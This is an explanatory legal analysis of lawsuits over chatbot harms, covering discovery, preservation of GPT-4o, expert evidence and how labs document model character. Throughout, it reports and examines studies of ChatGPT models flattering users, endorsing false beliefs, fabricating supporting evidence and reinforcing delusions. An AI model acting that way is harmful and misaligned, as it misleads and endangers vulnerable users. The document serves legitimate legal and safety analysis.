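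Monaco had spent two to five hours preparing and had spoken only to lawyers. He said "don't know" more than 40 times, and OpenAI's lawyer objected more than 200 times. Monaco could not estimate how many evaluations OpenAI had run on its filter. When the plaintiffs asked who could answer one of their questions about numbers, he was not sure any single person could.

That answer may have been honest, because several teams at an AI company can test the same model without keeping a central list. But Wang explained that a company has to gather the information reasonably available from its documents and staff. If a properly prepared witness still cannot answer, the company may be held to that lack of knowledge at trial. She noted that OpenAI had agreed to another three and a half hours of questioning. She postponed any decision on sanctions, which could include treating certain answers as admissions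 by OpenAI.

California has a similar procedure for questioning companies. A plaintiff in the injury cases could ask how many times OpenAI tested the restored GPT-4o for sycophancy in May 2025, who saw the results and what they did next. If OpenAI answered that it didn't know, that would damage its defence, particularly under the risk-benefit test, where it has to justify its design.

### Legal advice and the facts behind it

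Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice, but not the facts they discussed. If an engineer sends a lawyer a set of sycophancy scores and asks about the legal risk, the question and the lawyer's reply are privileged, but the scores are not. The company also cannot make an ordinary release test privileged by copying a lawyer on the email that reports it. Plaintiffs usually cannot obtain a test that a lawyer commissioned to defend a lawsuit, so they would have to run their own.

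Stein applied the distinction in a dispute about two datasets of pirated books, which OpenAI deleted in 2022. OpenAI had told the plaintiffs that it deleted the datasets because it was not using them, but later claimed that its reasons were privileged. Wang decided that OpenAI had given up the privilege. Stein (2026), in *Opinion & Order*, reversed her because OpenAI's statement that it was not using the datasets had not revealed any legal advice. But he also called it improper for OpenAI's lawyer to stop a witness from answering a question about unprivileged facts.

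Under the decision, a company that claims it believed in good faith that its conduct was lawful may lose the privilege and have to disclose the legal advice behind that belief. Stein distinguished this from OpenAI's position, which was only a denial that it had infringed copyright wilfully. In an injury case, OpenAI could deny that it had consciously disregarded users' safety without losing the privilege. If it argued instead that its lawyers had reviewed the launch and found no problem, the plaintiffs could ask to see what the lawyers wrote.

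### Discovery in the injury cases

Defendants can also use discovery to seek records from plaintiffs. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked Adam Raine's family for a list of people who attended his memorial service, along with eulogies, photographs and videos. The family's lawyers called the request "intentional harassment". The request has some legal basis, since a wrongful death award covers the loss of a relationship, and people who knew Adam might describe other troubles in his life. But OpenAI could identify those witnesses by asking for the names of his close friends, teachers and doctors. Demanding the full list of attendees seems excessive, and California judges can narrow requests that invade people's privacy.

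Plaintiffs can't easily resist less intrusive requests. A plaintiff who blames ChatGPT for a mental illness will usually have to produce medical records, and probably conversations with other chatbots. Brooks's chats with Gemini, for example, are directly relevant to when he began to doubt his theory.

In their petition to the Superior Court of California, the lawyers seeking to coordinate the cases predicted discovery of "terabytes of electronically stored data". No ruling by Schulman on what OpenAI must produce has become public. The August 2026 order reported by MLex dealt only with the plaintiffs' choice of lead lawyers.

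The most important ruling on records in an injury case came on 3 December 2026, in the federal suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused a request by OpenAI and Altman to keep the shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She found that they had given no compelling reason to override the public's usual access to court records, and that the press had already reported many of the messages. She ordered the conversations released on 8 December, except those about weapons and explosives.

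OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law. Corley pointed out that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. Corley also rejected the plaintiffs' request to black out possible sexual content involving a minor, because the suits are partly about how ChatGPT allegedly responded to such prompts from someone who had said she was a minor with mental health problems.

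She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. That finding leaves open whether the Act can ever cover chatbots, but it could matter to people injured by someone else's use of one. If the Act did apply, a plaintiff like Doe, whose former boyfriend allegedly stalked her with ChatGPT's help, would have trouble getting his conversations from OpenAI without his consent. If it did not, she would have to overcome only the ordinary objections about relevance and privacy.

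### Preserving a product that keeps changing

A company must keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), a California appeals court held that this duty begins when a suit is probable, not merely possible. OpenAI's duty to keep evidence about GPT-4o began no later than August 2025, when the Raines sued. Plaintiffs may argue that it began that spring, when users were emailing OpenAI's leaders about strange conversations, but those emails did not necessarily make a lawsuit probable.

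Chat logs can be hard to obtain because users delete them and privacy laws can require a company to erase them. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang refused to make OpenAI keep all its logs for the copyright cases, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. OpenAI did not commit to this. On 13 May, Wang ordered it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even when a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it (*Order*, 2025). OpenAI (2025) objected on 3 June. Judge Stein rejected the objection later that month, reasoning that some users might delete chats because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

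A similar argument applies to injury cases. Someone who is hiding suicidal thoughts from their family has a reason to delete their chats, so the surviving logs may understate the problem. But forcing a company to keep those chats would make it break a promise to the people most likely to need privacy. An order limited to accounts that the company's software has flagged as high-risk would affect far fewer people.

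Wang's order required OpenAI to keep newly deleted chats until 26 September 2025. It covered most of the period in which Brooks, Jacob Irwin and Stein-Erik Soelberg allegedly became more delusional. It did not cover any of Adam Raine's conversations that were deleted before his death in April. Injury plaintiffs would also need their own court order to use material that OpenAI had kept for the newspapers.

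Logs record only part of what produced a reply. To reconstruct a conversation, an expert would need the model's weights and the versions of the system prompt, filters and memory software in use at the time, which the company can change whenever it likes. A plaintiff who fears that evidence will disappear can ask for early discovery. Apple did so in a trade-secrets suit against OpenAI, and the judge called its concerns about preservation "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*.

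The consequences of losing evidence depend partly on the court. A federal judge must find that the company meant to deprive the other side of lost electronic evidence before telling jurors to assume it was unfavourable to the company. If the company was merely careless, the judge can order measures that make up for the damage, such as letting the plaintiffs present evidence about the loss. California protects a company that loses data through the routine, good-faith operation of its systems, but *Victor Valley* held that this protection does not apply if the company already had a duty to keep the data.

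### Must OpenAI keep GPT-4o runnable?

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, ten days after the California cases were coordinated. The company said in its announcement, quoted by Dupré in Futurism, that this would let it concentrate on the models most people use. Withdrawing a model from an app does not erase its weights, but no published order or agreement requires OpenAI to keep GPT-4o in working condition for the lawsuits.

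The general duty to preserve evidence probably requires OpenAI to keep GPT-4o's weights, which are the central part of the product in these suits. In a case about a defective machine, a manufacturer that destroyed the only surviving example would expect sanctions. Storage is cheap, since a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take up 2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for as long as the company exists, so such a policy is evidently practical.

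Keeping the model runnable costs more, because OpenAI would have to maintain compatible software and occasionally supply suitable chips. In litigation with dozens of plaintiffs, it seems proportionate to run the model in a secure setting for a few weeks so that both sides' experts can test it. OpenAI would not have to offer it to the public. OpenAI could more fairly object to keeping every experimental version it made during training, but the plaintiffs should be able to identify a few that matter, such as those from before, during and after the April update.

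### Getting the evidence before a jury

A document that plaintiffs obtain in discovery may still be inadmissible. Staff messages can be hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true. Suppose an OpenAI researcher wrote to a colleague, "This model agrees with anything." Federal courts treat an employee's statement about their own work as the company's, so a jury in *Lyons* could take the message as evidence that the model was sycophantic. California generally requires the speaker to have had authority to speak for the company, which usually means a senior manager. In the coordinated cases, the plaintiffs might be able to use the message only to show that OpenAI had been warned. They would then need test results to prove that the warning was right.

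Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff cannot use a safety improvement made after the injury as evidence of negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The main reason is that companies might hesitate to improve a product if every improvement could be used against them. The plaintiff can still use the improvement for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company denies it.

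California has a similar rule for negligence, but its Supreme Court refused to apply it to strict liability in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). The plaintiff blamed an accident on the aluminium in a vehicle's gear box, and after the accident the manufacturer switched to malleable iron. The court thought a mass producer was unlikely to leave a dangerous product unimproved, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep one improvement out of evidence. The argument is at least as strong for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. In 1984 the court extended *Ault* to warnings added after an injury.

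The difference could affect the two suits over the deaths in Connecticut. OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored much better on sycophancy, days after Soelberg killed his mother and himself. In the mother's case, which is in state court, the jury could consider GPT-5 as evidence that GPT-4o's design was defective, though the judge would probably tell jurors to ignore it when deciding negligence. In the son's case, which is in federal court, Rule 407 would probably exclude it.

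Federal courts have generally not treated a later test or investigation as a fix. The son's estate could therefore argue that jurors should see GPT-4o's sycophancy score in the GPT-5 system card, even if they cannot hear that OpenAI replaced the model. GPT-5 also counts as a later fix only for people hurt before its release, such as someone hurt in May 2025. If GPT-4o hurt someone that October, OpenAI already had GPT-5 as an alternative.

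### The European Union's new rules

Most European courts do not give claimants American-style discovery, so a family there could find it much harder to obtain a company's tests. The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly changes this for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it covers medically recognised damage to psychological health.

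A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and take steps to protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an accessible way, which could help when the evidence is a spreadsheet of reward scores. The company can ask for relevant evidence from the claimant too.

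If a company fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. If a product's technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for claimants to prove a defect or a causal link, the court must presume it once they show that it is likely. The company can rebut each presumption with evidence.

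The presumption about complexity may be the most useful one in chatbot cases, because few families could pay experts to examine a language model. A claimant with a long history of depression would still have to show that the chatbot was a likely cause of the injury. The Directive also differs from *Ault* on later improvements. A court may not find a product defective solely because a better product or an update was available or came out later. In a similar case, a claimant could still cite GPT-5's lower score, but would need other evidence that the older model was less safe than people were entitled to expect.

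The 1985 Directive still governs products placed on the market before the deadline, so a European injured by GPT-4o in 2025 cannot rely on the new rules. Those rules could cover a chatbot launched earlier if the company later modified it substantially, and courts will have to decide whether a new round of post-training is a substantial modification.

Each member state must write the Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. If a state is late, a claimant there cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company. The national courts would have to interpret their existing law in line with the Directive as far as possible, but that might not give the claimant a presumption that the existing law lacks.

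## What may expert witnesses say about a model's behaviour?

Jurors cannot interpret a reward signal or a set of model weights without help, so expert witnesses will explain much of a company's technical record to them. Ordinary witnesses mostly describe what they saw and heard, but an expert may also give an opinion, such as that GPT-4o was more sycophantic than it needed to be. The judge first decides whether the expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear the opinion, and that decision can end a case. If the judge excludes a plaintiff's only expert on whether sycophancy can cause psychosis, the plaintiff will probably lose at summary judgment.

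### The judge as gatekeeper

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to keep unreliable expert evidence from juries. It suggested they ask whether anyone has tested the expert's method, how often the method gives wrong answers, and whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted it. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires that the testimony help the jury, that it rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the expert apply those methods reliably to the case.

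An amendment in December 2023 clarified that the side calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been leaving such questions to the jury. The change generally helps defendants, because plaintiffs must prove causation and often need an expert to do it.

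California's courts follow *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), which requires judges to exclude expert opinions that are speculative, rest on unsuitable material, or do not follow from that material. Judges may not, however, choose between competing experts. In *Sargon*, a small maker of dental implants sued the university over a clinical trial, and the company's expert estimated very large lost profits by comparing the company with the industry's leaders. The state's Supreme Court agreed with the trial judge that this was speculation.

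Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court discussed two later appeal decisions in her ruling on experts in California's *Social Media Cases* (2025). One was *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), in which a railway worker's son blamed diesel exhaust for his father's lymphoma. The trial judge excluded three experts because no study had linked diesel exhaust to that cancer. The appeals court reversed, holding that an expert can infer a cause from the available evidence even if no published study has reached the same conclusion. Otherwise, the first victims of a new hazard could lose only because the research was unfinished.

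In *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), by contrast, an appeals court upheld the exclusion of an expert who thought a diabetes drug could cause heart failure. He had relied on one trial, whose investigators warned that the finding might be a false positive, and had not considered other human studies that found no link.

Federal judges can be stricter about gaps in the research. In March 2026, a court in northern California excluded the plaintiffs' causation experts in more than 100 cases about heavy metals in baby food, according to Winston & Strawn's *A Recipe for Exclusion* (2026). The experts had argued that baby food could cause autism and attention-deficit disorder, based on studies of lead and arsenic from any source. The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, is also presiding over the Tumbler Ridge suits against OpenAI.

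The difference between the two systems could affect the suits over the deaths in Connecticut. A jury in the mother's state case might hear an expert on GPT-4o and delusions even if the judge in the son's federal case excluded the same expert.

### The experts a plaintiff needs

A case about a trait usually needs experts from several fields, because few people are qualified to explain both a model's training and a patient's illness.

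| Field | What the expert must establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | How often this version showed the trait, what produced it, and whether a change would have reduced it | Replies alone do not show what happened to the user |
| Product safety | Which tests and safeguards a careful company would have used, and at what cost | The industry has few settled standards for model character |
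| Psychiatry | What illness the plaintiff had, when it began, and whether the chatbot probably contributed | If the user has died, the psychiatrist has only records and relatives' accounts |
| Epidemiology | Whether the trait can raise the rate of an illness among users | Psychosis and suicide are rare, and users who are becoming ill may talk to a chatbot more |

Experts also must not guess what a company was thinking. Kuhl let Gary Goldfield, an expert for the social media plaintiffs, testify about causation and use the companies' internal documents, but she did not let him say that the companies knew or should have known that children were especially vulnerable. She barred the plaintiffs' experts from discussing the companies' intentions, according to Bloomberg's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025). In a chatbot case, an expert could explain that rewarding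 thumbs-up ratings tends to increase flattery, but the plaintiffs' lawyers would need documents or employee testimony to prove that OpenAI wanted that result.

### Causation experts in the social media cases

Judge Kuhl allowed ten of the plaintiffs' eleven experts on general causation to testify and excluded one who had given no methodology (Bronstad, 2025, *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs’ Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*). The companies had objected that the experts could not separate the harm done by features such as endless scrolling from the harm done by other users' posts, for which Section 230 protects the companies.

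Kuhl answered that Section 230 does not bar a design claim just because the injury also required some content. She added that an expert on general causation only has to show that a design can cause a kind of harm. The jury can then separate that harm from harm with other causes, as it does when a wrongly dismissed employee was also going through a divorce. Many of the studies had found harm regardless of what the young people were viewing, which suggested that the design itself contributed.

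A chatbot company could not raise this objection in the same form, since its own model generates the replies. But it could argue under the First Amendment that an expert had measured the effect of particular ideas rather than of a tendency such as sycophancy. An expert who had studied the same tendency across many subjects would have a good answer to that argument.

Goldfield had used the Bradford Hill criteria, nine considerations that help scientists decide whether a statistical link is causal. They include the strength of the link, whether the exposure came before the illness, and whether more exposure brings more harm. The companies complained that he had grouped many mental harms together. They cited Cote (2023), who in *In re Acetaminophen*, a case about a painkiller taken during pregnancy, had criticised experts for combining autism with other disorders. Kuhl distinguished that case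 because the social media plaintiffs allege a wide range of mental and emotional harm. A plaintiff who alleges only psychosis could not rely on that distinction, and studies of loneliness or dependence would do little to prove her claim.

Plaintiffs may not need an expert to prove some injuries. Kuhl noted that juries can award damages for emotional distress without expert testimony. At a later hearing, a defence lawyer told her that only an expert can identify the medical cause of a physical injury, and she asked where to draw the line if a distressed person has seen a doctor. Allan Brooks could probably describe his own distress to a jury, but he would need a psychiatrist to say that ChatGPT had made him psychotic.

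A psychiatrist would also have to address other possible causes of the plaintiff's harm. In April 2026, Judge Kuhl refused to exclude evidence of such causes, such as sexual assault, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026).

In the federal litigation, Judge Gonzalez Rogers admitted much of the plaintiffs' causation testimony too. Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026) criticises her for letting the jury decide questions that the rule's 2023 amendment assigns to the judge. The firm was writing for defence lawyers, but AI companies will probably repeat its complaint that the experts stretched general research to cover particular features.

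On 30 March 2026, Gonzalez Rogers also rejected three opinions from two defence experts, so the companies could not present expert testimony that social media isn't harmful for children, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026). An AI company that wants an expert to testify that its chatbot is harmless will also need reliable evidence.

### Research on delusional spirals

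Some researchers study delusional spirals by simulating the user. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematical model of a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence she receives.

The user starts by giving equal odds to a true and a false answer to a question. In each round she voices one of them, and is more likely to voice an answer the surer she is of it. The chatbot then draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random, while a sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the answer she just voiced, making up evidence if necessary.

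If the user thinks the chatbot is impartial, each reply that supports an answer multiplies her odds on that answer by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. If she starts at even odds and gets 12 more replies for the false answer than for the true one, her odds on the false answer rise to about 130 to 1 (1.5 to the 12th power), which is more than 99 per cent certainty. As she becomes surer of the false answer, she voices it more often, so the chatbot supports it more often.

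The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when a tenth of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic, and half the time when all of them were. A chatbot that invented evidence at random misled the user less often than a sycophantic one, which suggests that agreeing with users does harm beyond that of ordinary errors.

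Limiting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still select the truths that suited the user. Telling the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped. But a moderately sycophantic chatbot still misled her more often than an impartial one did, and she could easily detect flattery only when it was very frequent. Plaintiffs could cite this result against a company that relies on a general warning.

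The model is good evidence against the claim that only an irrational person would believe a flattering chatbot, but it is much weaker evidence about illness. The simulated user hears only from the chatbot, and the researchers chose plausible numbers instead of measuring them in real people. The user also becomes certain of something false, which is not the same as becoming psychotic.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 with a simulated user. They instructed another model, Kimi K2, to play someone who was drawn to conspiracies or grand theories, or who showed signs of psychosis. Kimi K2 held 56 conversations of 20 turns with the two chatbots. Two research assistants graded each reply for four good behaviours, such as pushing back, and four bad ones, such as sycophancy or reinforcing a delusion.

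In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5, after weighting for severity. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The two models referred the user to help about equally often, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end. The results support a claim that OpenAI could reduce these behaviours. However, they measure only what a user would be exposed to, because the user was simulated by Kimi K2, which cannot fall ill. The test conversations were also only 20 turns long, far shorter than those in the lawsuits.

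Two collections of real cases link chatbots to harm, but neither shows how many of the people would have become just as ill without a chatbot. Chandra and colleagues cite the Human Line Project, a support group that has documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals. Søren Østergaard, who had raised the possibility of such cases in 2023, and his colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences. These people were already receiving psychiatric care, so the study is better evidence that a chatbot can worsen an illness than that it can start one. To estimate the relative risk, an epidemiologist would need a cohort study that follows similar people who used more and less sycophantic versions of a chatbot.

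Under *Garner*, a California expert could combine the simulations, the case reports and the experiments in which sycophancy made people more certain of their opinions. That evidence is probably enough to reach a jury if the expert is careful about its gaps. A federal judge might decide, as Judge Corley did in the baby food litigation, that too many steps separate the research from the illness.

### A rerun test with invented numbers

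A plaintiff can also have an expert test the model itself. Suppose a man sent ChatGPT 400 messages over 20 days while his false belief grew. A machine-learning expert selects every twentieth message, so she cannot pick only the worst moments. For each of these 20 messages, she loads the real conversation up to and including that message and generates 100 replies from the version of the model he used. She then repeats this with a version trained the same way except with less reward for users' approval. People who don't know which version produced a reply mark it as harmful if it endorses the false belief.

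| Invented results | Original version | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful replies | 640 | 160 |
| Rate | 32% | 8% |

This result would show that the harmful replies in his transcript were not isolated, and that the modification removes three-quarters of such replies. That is strong evidence for a safer alternative design, provided the modified version still performs well on ordinary tasks.

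The test proves less about causation. At these rates, he would have received about 128 harmful replies from the original version and 32 from the modified one. If one such reply was enough to cause his breakdown, the modification would not have prevented it. But suppose his psychiatrist concludes that the cause was heavy daily reinforcement, defined as at least five harmful replies in a day of 20 messages. If replies are independent, the chance of such a day is 82 per cent with the original version and 2 per cent with the modified one. Over 20 days, he would have had about 16 such days with the original version and probably none with the modified one. The test results are therefore much more useful when combined with a psychiatrist's evidence about how the illness developed.

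### How a company could attack the test

Random variation is a serious problem if the expert runs the test only once. She might count 6 harmful replies out of 20 from the original version and 2 out of 20 from the modified one. Even if the versions were equally harmful, chance would produce a gap that large, in either direction, almost a quarter of the time. With 2,000 replies from each, the margin of error on the 24-point gap is at most about 2.4 points. But all those replies come from one man's conversation, so they cannot show how the model responds to other users.

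The company could also object that the modified version is continuing a conversation it did not write. By the 300th message, the transcript contains hundreds of flattering replies, and a model tends to continue in the same manner. But this flaw may cause the test to understate the benefit of the modification. The expert could start again from the first message, but a person or another model would then have to write the plaintiff's messages.

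A stronger objection is that an expert's test may leave out software that the app runs alongside the model. Kirgis and colleagues tested the models both in the ChatGPT app and through OpenAI's API, the connection that developers' programs use to reach a model. OpenAI provides those API versions so that people can evaluate the chatbot's behaviour. Yet GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the app, where it referred the user to help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app, so an expert who tests only the API cannot assume that the error favours one side. The plaintiff's stored memories and the original system prompt could also change the replies, and the audit did not test the effect of memory.

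The model's version matters just as much. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5's API with another researcher's from August. Bad behaviours outnumbered good ones by about ten to one in August, but good ones outnumbered bad ones by a similar factor in October, although the model's name was the same. A judge could therefore reasonably exclude a rerun on the version OpenAI offers at the time of trial. The expert needs the original weights, if the company has kept them, and proof that they are the right ones.

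Finally, many experts will use a model to score the replies, because reading thousands takes a long time. Suppose that the scorer misses 10 per cent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. If the true rates of harmful replies are 32 and 8 per cent, it would report 32.2 and 11.8 per cent, shrinking the gap from 24 points to about 20. A scorer with the same error rates on both versions therefore understates the difference between them. A scorer whose error rates differ between versions could bias the comparison, for example if it marks replies with a cool tone as harmless even when they endorse a delusion. People should check a random sample from each version without knowing which version produced each reply.

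Human scorers are also imperfect. The audit's two research assistants agreed only moderately on individual behaviours, with a correlation of 0.41, and each agreed more with GPT-5's scores than with the other assistant's. The main results were the same whoever did the grading, and a judge should want to see this kind of check.

An expert also has to disclose the work on time. In July 2026, Judge Kuhl barred parts of a late expert report from Snap, partly because the plaintiff could not fairly respond to it, according to Daily Journal's *Judge narrows expert testimony ahead of second social media bellwether trial* (2026). An expert can always rerun a test of a model, but results disclosed late could be excluded in the same way.

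### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 already applies when an expert relies on an AI system, so it would cover the rerun test and a model that scores the replies. It does not clearly apply when someone with no expertise presents an AI system's output. For example, a paralegal might print out a program's finding that 80 per cent of a chatbot's messages were sycophantic without knowing how the program works.

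The federal committee on evidence rules proposed Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Public comments were mixed. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association thought the existing rules were enough, while the American Civil Liberties Union thought courts already faced the problem the rule would address.

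On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. A revised draft, which Furman reproduces, would normally require an expert to explain how the AI produced the evidence. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof, such as validation studies with a low error rate. The committee planned to consult technical experts in the autumn. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by about early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, the rule could not take effect until more than three years after May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

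The draft could still help judges assess a rerun test under Rule 702. Its notes suggest asking whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether the opposing side and independent evaluators have access to the system. A company that attacks the plaintiff's test while refusing access to the old model would be in a weak position on access.

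The law professor Jeffrey Bellin instead proposes treating statements by an AI as hearsay, in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). A witness could then not repeat a chatbot's statements unless an exception applied. Most of a plaintiff's transcript should still be admissible, because it shows what the user read, whether or not the replies were true. But Brooks and Jacob Irwin would find it harder to use ChatGPT's later admissions of fault to prove that OpenAI had done something wrong.

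## What do these rules imply for how labs document and test model character?

No court has ruled on how an AI company should document or test a model's character. Some practices follow fairly directly from rulings about cars, loaders and medical products, while others rest only on reasonable guesses about how a judge or jury would apply those rulings to a chatbot. The main difficulty is that when a company writes down a risk, it can later use the record to show that it took care, but plaintiffs can use the same record to prove that it knew about the risk.

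### How a record can help or hurt

The best-known example is the Ford Pinto, a small car that Ford began designing in 1968. In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The fire killed the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burned her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), the California Court of Appeal upheld punitive damages against Ford, largely because of what its managers had known.

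In Ford's own crash tests, Pintos had leaked fuel at 21 miles an hour. Changes costing $15.30 a car would have made the tank safe in a collision like Gray's. The test results went up the chain of command to the executives who approved the car. At a meeting in April 1971, managers discussed a report on how much Ford would save by putting off fixes. The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

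The court's reasoning was too narrow to imply that companies should write less down. Ford argued that the jury instruction on malice would let a plaintiff attack almost any design decision, because a safer alternative nearly always exists. The judges agreed that the instruction should refer to a probability of injury rather than a possibility, but they thought the wording had not misled the jurors. California has since made punitive damages harder to win. An AI lab therefore shouldn't face them just for listing sycophancy as a risk. It could face them if managers know that a version will probably injure people, have a cheap remedy, and release the version unchanged to save money or keep users talking.

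Keeping fewer records would not have fully protected Ford either. Harley Copp, the former executive in charge of its crash tests, testified that senior managers went ahead with production although they knew the tank was vulnerable.

A lab is no safer if it avoids testing. In *West v. Johnson & Johnson* (1985), another California appeals court upheld punitive damages for a woman who developed toxic shock syndrome, partly because the company had not tested its tampons adequately after users complained. A lab with no test results would also struggle under *Barker*, the loader case, which requires a manufacturer to prove that its design's benefits outweigh its risks.

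Writing down trade-offs can still hurt a lab in court. The risk-benefit test depends on them, but jurors may punish a company for calculating them. The economist W. Kip Viscusi tested this on nearly 500 mock jurors in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000). He found that a cost-benefit analysis did not protect a car maker from punitive damages, and that awards were larger if the company had put a higher value on a life. A lab would be wise to compare a precaution's benefits with its drawbacks for users, such as colder replies, and to keep expected revenue out of both the decision and the document.

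### When a model breaks its own specification

A behaviour specification creates a different risk, because it sets a public standard that plaintiffs can show the model failed to meet. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a police driver, California's Supreme Court let jurors consider an employer's safety rules as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of what reasonable care required. OpenAI's Model Spec could similarly support a negligence claim over sycophancy. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' specifications, cites the April 2025 GPT-4o update as an example of a model failing to do so.

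OpenAI would probably answer that the Spec is a goal. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a target and denies that current models follow it perfectly. That is a good answer to a false advertising claim but a weaker one to a negligence claim, because OpenAI also wrote that it usually aims the Spec no more than three months ahead of its models, and that it treats training that teaches the opposite of the Spec as "a serious bug". The Spec had included a rule against sycophancy since February 2025, about three months before Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi.

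OpenAI also says it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This commitment could matter more for later releases. Plaintiffs with access to launch decisions and engagement data could check whether OpenAI kept it. If managers had kept a flattering version because people returned to it more often, the commitment would make their decision look worse.

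OpenAI has also published scores for how well its models follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent of tests, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent. The tests cover every kind of rule, including whether a model answers only in a single haiku when told to, and the scores count all failures equally. OpenAI also wrote some of the rules after it had trained GPT-4o. A jury could easily misread GPT-4o's score as proof that the model was defective 28 per cent of the time.

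The same scores would be weak evidence for the defence. The 596 test prompts cover 225 parts of the Spec, an average of fewer than three for each. A model that broke a rule 10 per cent of the time would pass three independent tests of it 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The prompts are also short conversations about everyday situations, while the lawsuits mostly concern long conversations. Guo and Wolfe list longer conversations as future work.

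### Testable and aspirational wording

Some rules are much easier to test than others. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI wrote that the factual parts of an answer should not change with how a user phrases the question. Tests like those of Sharma and colleagues measure this directly. OpenAI also wants the model to be "a firm sounding board", but two sensible graders could disagree about whether a reply achieves this. Examples reduce that disagreement. In one, the model breaks the rule by praising a haiku without mentioning that it lacks the traditional syllable pattern.

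The rule against sycophancy has "user" authority, so a user can override it with an explicit instruction. The rule against encouraging self-harm, delusions or mania has "root" authority, so no user can override it. The model can therefore give a user uncritical praise of a poem if he asks for it, but should not agree that newscasters can read his thoughts, even if he asks it to. This division is sensible if the model can recognise a delusion, which may be difficult in a case like Brooks's.

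Even the stricter rule leaves room for judgement. OpenAI tells the model to affirm a user's feelings without affirming an "ungrounded belief" that might cause distress. In its newscaster example, the approved reply to a user who doesn't seem upset begins "That's interesting" and asks about times when the broadcasts did not match his thoughts. Some jurors would find that too gentle, though a psychiatrist might defend it as the best way to keep him talking and thinking.

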